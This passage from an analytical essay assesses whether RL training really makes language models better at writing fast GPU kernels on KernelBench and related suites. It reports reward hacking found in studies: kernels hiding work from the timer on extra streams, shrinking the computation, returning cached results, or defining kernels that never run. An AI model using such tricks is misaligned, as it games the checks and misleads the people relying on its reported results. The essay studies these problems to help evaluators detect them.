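which is highest when half the attempts succeed. Continuing to train the task writer, instead of freezing it halfway, raised the share of correct CUDA kernels on Level 2 from 64.4% to 69.6%. The share faster than PyTorch rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

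The result was very different in Triton, where 65.4% of the kernels on Level 2 were faster than PyTorch. *KernelZero* attributes the gap partly to Triton's built-in support for tiles and partly to a ban on NVIDIA's libraries in the CUDA answers. But Triton answers also had to do the computation in their own kernels, so the ban can't explain much of the gap. Precision may be another cause. Triton's matrix multiplication uses TF32 by default on the A100 GPUs in these experiments, while PyTorch's doesn't, and the harness's tolerance of 0.01 would often allow the resulting numerical error.

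The same question arises for the largest gain among the six selected operations, a matrix multiplication whose speedup rose from 0.12 to 4.42 with RL. Beating NVIDIA's library by that much would be surprising at equal precision. The researchers checked by hand that the kernels filled the whole output and handled its edges correctly, but they don't mention checking precision. If the kernel switched to TF32, RL partly taught the model to use a setting that the baseline had left off.

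## What a higher score after training does and does not show

Training raised the share of CUDA Agent's programs that ran faster than torch.compile from 27.2% to 96.8%. Such a rise shows that a model has become better at writing fast code only if four conditions hold: the test tasks were new to the model, the rise came from training rather than from extra attempts or better tools, the harness measured the trained model's results as accurately as the untrained model's, and the skill carries over to other tasks and hardware.

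### Tasks the model has already seen

Ouyang and colleagues call KernelBench an "evaluation-only benchmark". It has no official training split, so teams that train models make their own. Kevin's test set had 20 held-out KernelBench tasks and 80 new ones. *AdaExplore* (2026) draws its data from Level 1 and tests on Levels 2 and 3. This keeps the data separate from the test tasks, but Level 2 consists largely of chains of operations that also appear in Level 1. A good result on Level 2 shows that a system can combine familiar operations, but it is weaker evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar ones.

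Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained DeepSeek-V3 on data built from all 250 KernelBench tasks and reported its results on the same 250. During RL, each prompt contained two earlier programs with their measured speedups, and the model had to compare them before writing a new one. The earlier programs came from a database of successful answers that grew during training.

The final score is therefore the result of a long search on the test tasks. The search is useful to anyone who needs those 250 programs to run faster, but the score can't show how well the model would do on new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the model extends its abilities to "unseen kernels", but their KernelBench results can't support this because training used every task in the benchmark.

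Overlap can also be unintentional. In February 2025, METR published the best solutions its agents had found to KernelBench tasks, and any model with more recent training data may have been trained on them. Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that this problem is growing. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers wrote the start of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning and had it list its instructions. For a music task, the list included four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but that do not appear in the task's instructions. In ordinary attempts, the researchers flagged possible recall of hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 1 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

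Comparing a model's scores before and after training removes part of this problem, since both versions learned from the same public code. But training could still raise the score by making the model recall a memorised kernel more reliably. One way to check is to alter the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 tasks and on modified versions of them, and interprets the drop as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. A similar test for kernels could change the input shapes or the order of the operations.

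### Gains without any training

In the original KernelBench experiments, DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of Level 2 tasks in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per task, it did so on 37%. The model was the same in both cases, but a reader given only the two figures could easily mistake the increase for the result of successful training.

If the model had a 4% chance of success on every task, it would have scored 34% with ten attempts and 98% with a hundred. It actually scored 14% and 37%, so its chances were concentrated on some of the tasks. On others, more attempts did not help. Ouyang and colleagues found 34 convolution tasks in Level 1 for which DeepSeek-V3 never wrote a correct kernel in 100 attempts. Tasks like these are a good place to look for an effect of training, because luck and repetition are unlikely to explain a success on them.

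Feedback had an even larger effect on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how the model's fast_1 varied with the information it was given between calls. Each task allowed ten calls, and only the best kernel counted.

| What the model sees | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single call) | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Also errors, test results and running time | 41% | 62% | 12% |
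| Also a breakdown of where the time went | 43% | 72% | 18% |

The score on Level 2 doubled, a gain of 36 points. Letting the model see its previous kernel and try again added 8 of those points, and the rest came from information that the harness supplied. DeepSeek-V3 made much less use of the same information. It scored 6% on Level 2 with all the feedback, compared with 14% from ten independent attempts. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on whether the test allows revision, as it did for Kevin and the model trained on single attempts.

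METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested how much more the same models could do with better software and more money. The best of the original KernelBench answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave an average speedup of 1.05x. When METR ran these three models, all since superseded, in its own agent, the average rose to 1.81x.

The agent ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, it chose a starting point for the next from the original code and the finished programs, taking speed into account. It made 300 attempts per task, or 40 with the more expensive o1, and gave the models documentation for Triton and CUDA. The cost rose from around $1 to as much as $35. Speedups were still increasing after 200 to 300 attempts, so 1.81 was not the most these models could achieve.

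METR takes the geometric mean of the best speedup on each task and counts a task without improvement as 1, because a user could keep the original code. Further attempts can therefore raise the score but never lower it. METR attributes most of the gain to the agent software and better prompts. It also replaced KernelBench's timing method and removed 45 tasks it considered flawed.

CUDA-L1 compares search and training more directly, because it includes a version of the search that does not change the model's parameters. In the paper's first version, DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 12 of the 250 tasks with the best of five attempts. With the search alone, in which the model saw its own best earlier programs, it beat PyTorch on 174. After the full training, it did so on 242. By this count, 162 of the 230 additional tasks, or 70%, needed only the search.

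Li and colleagues later revised the measurements behind these counts, but the revised paper leads to much the same conclusion. Search alone beat PyTorch on just over 70% of tasks with each model they tried. The trained system beat PyTorch on 96% of tasks according to the paper's text, but on 226 tasks (90%) according to its main results table.

Training can produce gains that more attempts don't. Kevin solved far more of its test tasks than the model it was trained from, although both had the same budget and chances to revise.

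### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison tests the same model before and after training, on the same tasks, with the same prompt, programming language, GPU, baseline and precision. It also keeps the number of attempts, the feedback between them and the rule for choosing the final kernel the same.

Liu and colleagues let their 14-billion-parameter model revise its kernels over additional rounds. When they scored only the last round, 31.6% of its Level 2 kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. That rose to 47.8% when they scored the best of all rounds. GPT-5's figure was 28.6%. Comparing 47.8% with 28.6% would credit the training with a large lead, but most of that lead came from choosing among more kernels.

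Counting attempts isn't always enough, because training can also make answers longer. In Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, a funding proposal for a separate benchmark, the developer records the number of tokens used for each result. According to the proposal, a 15-fold speedup that took 800,000 tokens is a different claim from one that took 100,000.

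Some recent papers also control the search. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) runs its RL-trained model and several others through the same evolutionary search and compares their best scores generation by generation. *AdaExplore* gives agents 50 steps each unless it specifies otherwise. A common search makes models easier to compare, but they still differ in size and earlier training, so the most informative comparison is still between the trained model and the model it started from. Guo and colleagues made that comparison for DRTriton.

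A fair comparison also requires researchers to put effort into getting good results from the untrained model. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on its study, which included work on the agent and its prompts. If a team tunes the prompt for its trained model but tests the original with a default prompt, the comparison will overstate the effect of training.

Comparing models on equal budgets at test time still leaves out the cost of training. That cost hardly matters to a team that will optimise thousands of kernels, because the team pays it only once. A team with a dozen kernels might do better to spend the money on more attempts. METR estimated that, without any training, optimising a KernelBench task with o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100.

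Finally, a fair comparison reports correctness and speed separately, because fewer mistakes can raise a combined score, as they did with DPO on Mercury.

### Why optimisation finds the errors in a score

Even if the tasks are new and the budgets equal, the harness may be less accurate for the trained model than it was for the untrained one. The reason is selection. Suppose that a fraction q of a model's kernels exploit a flaw in the harness, and that each of these appears faster than any honest kernel. If the harness keeps the fastest of k independent attempts, the chance that it keeps a false one is

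$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

When q is 1%, the chance of at least one false kernel is 1% for a single attempt, 5% for five, 72% for 128 and 95% for 300. A search over many attempts can therefore fill a results table with false kernels even though the model rarely writes them.

Training goes further, because it raises q. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the model that maximises the reward minus the penalty writes each answer y with a probability

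$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose honest kernels earn a reward of 1 and false ones earn 3, and the original model writes false ones 1% of the time. At the optimum, the share of false kernels is 36% if β is 0.5 and 97% if β is 0.25. A real training run may stop well before it gets there, and it may never find a flaw that the original model has almost no chance of hitting upon.

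A harness that accurately ranks models that weren't trained against it can fail once a model is, because that model's score no longer contains the same error as the others' scores.

Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. Li and colleagues guarded carefully against this kind of error. They gave each program exclusive use of a GPU and alternated it with the PyTorch version, in random order, for 30 minutes. They threw out unstable timings, rounded speedups towards 1 and repeated the measurement of any speedup above 3 on a second GPU. But these steps would not remove an error that is the same each time a program is measured, and the paper's own figures suggest that such an error remained. The table compares the A100 results in the first version of the paper with those in the version of 29 July 2025, about a week later.

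| | First version | Version of 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Largest speedup | 449 | 120 |
| 75th percentile | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| 25th percentile | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Correct programs | 249 of 250 | 249 of 250 |

The mean fell by 82%. The 75th percentile also fell by more than two thirds, so a few extreme results can't account for the whole change. The number of correct programs stayed the same, so the change probably came from the timing rather than the output check.

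A likely cause is work on additional GPU streams, which a timer on the main stream misses. Li and colleagues list stream management among the ten techniques their programs used most often. METR had already discarded 17 solutions that used streams, because it couldn't time them reliably. The first version also tested the programs on five other GPUs and found mean speedups between 13.9 and 19.0, so testing on other hardware didn't expose the problem.

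Li and colleagues caught two other tricks during training. Some programs reduced the batch size or other dimensions so that they had less to compute, and some returned a saved result when an input arrived at a memory address they had seen before. The researchers then forbade both in the prompt. A prompt can make a trick less common, but training can bring it back as long as the harness still gives it a higher score.

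If the check used in training is weak, the finished model can still cheat. AutoTriton, a model trained to write Triton code, got no reward in training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model, about 10% of its Level 1 answers cheated, for example by defining a kernel and never calling it.

### Keeping the score and the skill together

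Despite the selection argument, training against a benchmark may still work if researchers repair its flaws, because writing faster code may again be the easiest way to a higher reward. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged KernelBench's tasks partly to give RL systems a cleaner signal. The check for unused kernels in Liu and colleagues' harness is better evidence that repairs help, because it reduced hacking and let the model keep making real improvements for longer.

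A claim that training made a model better at writing fast code needs both held-out tasks and a repaired harness. Held-out tasks expose a model that has memorised answers, but a trick that hides work from the timer is just as effective on new tasks. Catching that trick takes a repaired harness, which doesn't detect memorised answers.

It also helps to take the final score from checks that played no part in training. These can be much slower than the checks used to compute the reward, because they run once per kernel instead of hundreds of thousands of times. The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* work on existing kernels, so researchers can apply them to old results without generating new kernels. The gap between the original score and the stricter one then gives a lower bound on how much of the rise came from errors in the original harness, since the stricter checks will have errors too.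 If the team then uses the stricter score to choose between training runs, it will start to select for runs that exploit those errors as well, though more slowly.

The reply is weakened by the fact that somebody has to find each flaw. Li and colleagues write that such tricks can't be anticipated and are only discovered during training. CUDA-L1 supports this, since its team had already dealt with two of them before its first results appeared. A large gain on a repaired harness is much better evidence than one on the original, but the fastest kernels still need to be checked.

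### Other suites and other hardware

Even a real gain may be limited to tasks like those in training. KernelBenchX tested AutoTriton on a different suite. AutoTriton wrote correct kernels for 17.0% of the tasks, and Claude, a general-purpose model, did so for 22.7%. On KernelBench's Level 2, Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's kernels were both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, although only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. The gap suggests that a score on one suite is a poor guide to the score on the other. It doesn't measure lost skill, because the suites differ in their tasks and tests.

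AutoTriton's correct kernels had a higher average speedup than Claude's on KernelBenchX (1.35 versus 1.26), but AutoTriton produced only about 30 correct kernels, compared with Claude's 40. If a user kept PyTorch wherever a kernel was wrong, the average speedup over all 176 tasks would be 1.06 for both models, assuming the published figures are arithmetic means.

Wang and colleagues' results show that the specialised model, AutoTriton, didn't outperform a general one on this suite. They didn't test the model AutoTriton was trained from, so its training may still have brought a large improvement. The results table also lists KernelLLM, another model specialised for Triton, with no correct kernels, but the description of the experiment lists DeepSeek-Coder, a general coding model, instead. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the zero can't be used as evidence about specialised training.

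The mix of tasks in a benchmark may affect a model's score more than its training does. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the category of a task explained 9.4% of the variation in correctness, while the choice of method explained only 3.3%. On one simple task, where each output depends on a single input, AutoTriton, Claude and an agent all reached a speedup of about 3.35. None of the five methods solved any of the quantisation tasks, which require converting numbers to a lower precision and back, and all five failed on 72% of the fusion tasks. A model can therefore appear to have lost skill on a new suite because the suite has more tasks of the difficult kinds.

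METR found more encouraging signs of transfer in a small experiment. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of its agents' best solutions to Levels 1 to 3, then tested it on 14 new tasks based on more modern networks, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The fine-tuning closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. The new tasks were much more complex than most of the training examples, but METR warns against relying on the result because there were only 14 of them.

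Claims about other GPUs often concern existing kernels rather than the model. Li and colleagues took the programs that CUDA-L1 had optimised on an A100 and timed them on four other GPUs. The table gives the revised results. The last column uses a stricter baseline, PyTorch with CUDA graphs, which reduces launch time and worked for 206 to 229 of the tasks.

| GPU | Mean speedup | Median speedup | More than 1% faster | Median over CUDA graphs |
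|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 | 1.20 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 1.32 | 218 of 250 | 1.04 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 1.31 | 215 of 250 | 1.16 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 226 of 250 | 1.09 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 1.18 | 201 of 250 | 1.28 |

Most of the programs remained faster than default PyTorch. The H100 has the highest mean speedup because one program ran 368 times as fast there, but its median is lower than the A100's. When the baseline uses CUDA graphs, the typical gain on the H100 almost disappears, which suggests that much of it came from launching fewer kernels. These figures don't show whether the model could write a good new kernel for an H100, since it wrote nothing for that GPU.

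*LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that reports of kernel results often fail to distinguish between correctness, broad speedups and a few enormous speedups. In its main, harder test of usefulness, an agent puts each new kernel into the code of a real model and keeps it only if the whole model still gives correct results and responds faster. A kernel that passes is useful in at least one setting outside the benchmark.

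### Checks for a reported training gain

The table lists questions to ask of a reported gain, with the kind of answer that should raise or lower a reader's confidence.

| Question | More convincing | Less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Were the test tasks new? | Tasks written or altered after the training data was collected | The same 250 tasks for training and testing |
| What is the comparison? | The same model before training | Only other companies' models |
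| Did both sides get the same help? | Equal attempts, tokens, feedback and search, with one rule for picking the final kernel | The best of many rounds against a single attempt |
| How strong is the baseline? | The fastest PyTorch configuration, at the same precision | Eager mode with TF32 off, against kernels that may use it |
| Which harness gave the final score? | Separate checks that training never used, and an audit of the fastest kernels | The harness that supplied the reward |
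| Did speed improve, or only correctness? | Speed on the tasks that both versions solved | One combined score |
| Do a few tasks dominate? | The median, and fast_p at several thresholds | The mean alone |
| Could it be chance? | Many test tasks and repeated training runs | 14 tasks, where one success is worth 7 percentage points |
| Does the skill carry over? | New kernels for other suites and GPUs, or a faster complete program | Old kernels timed again on another GPU |
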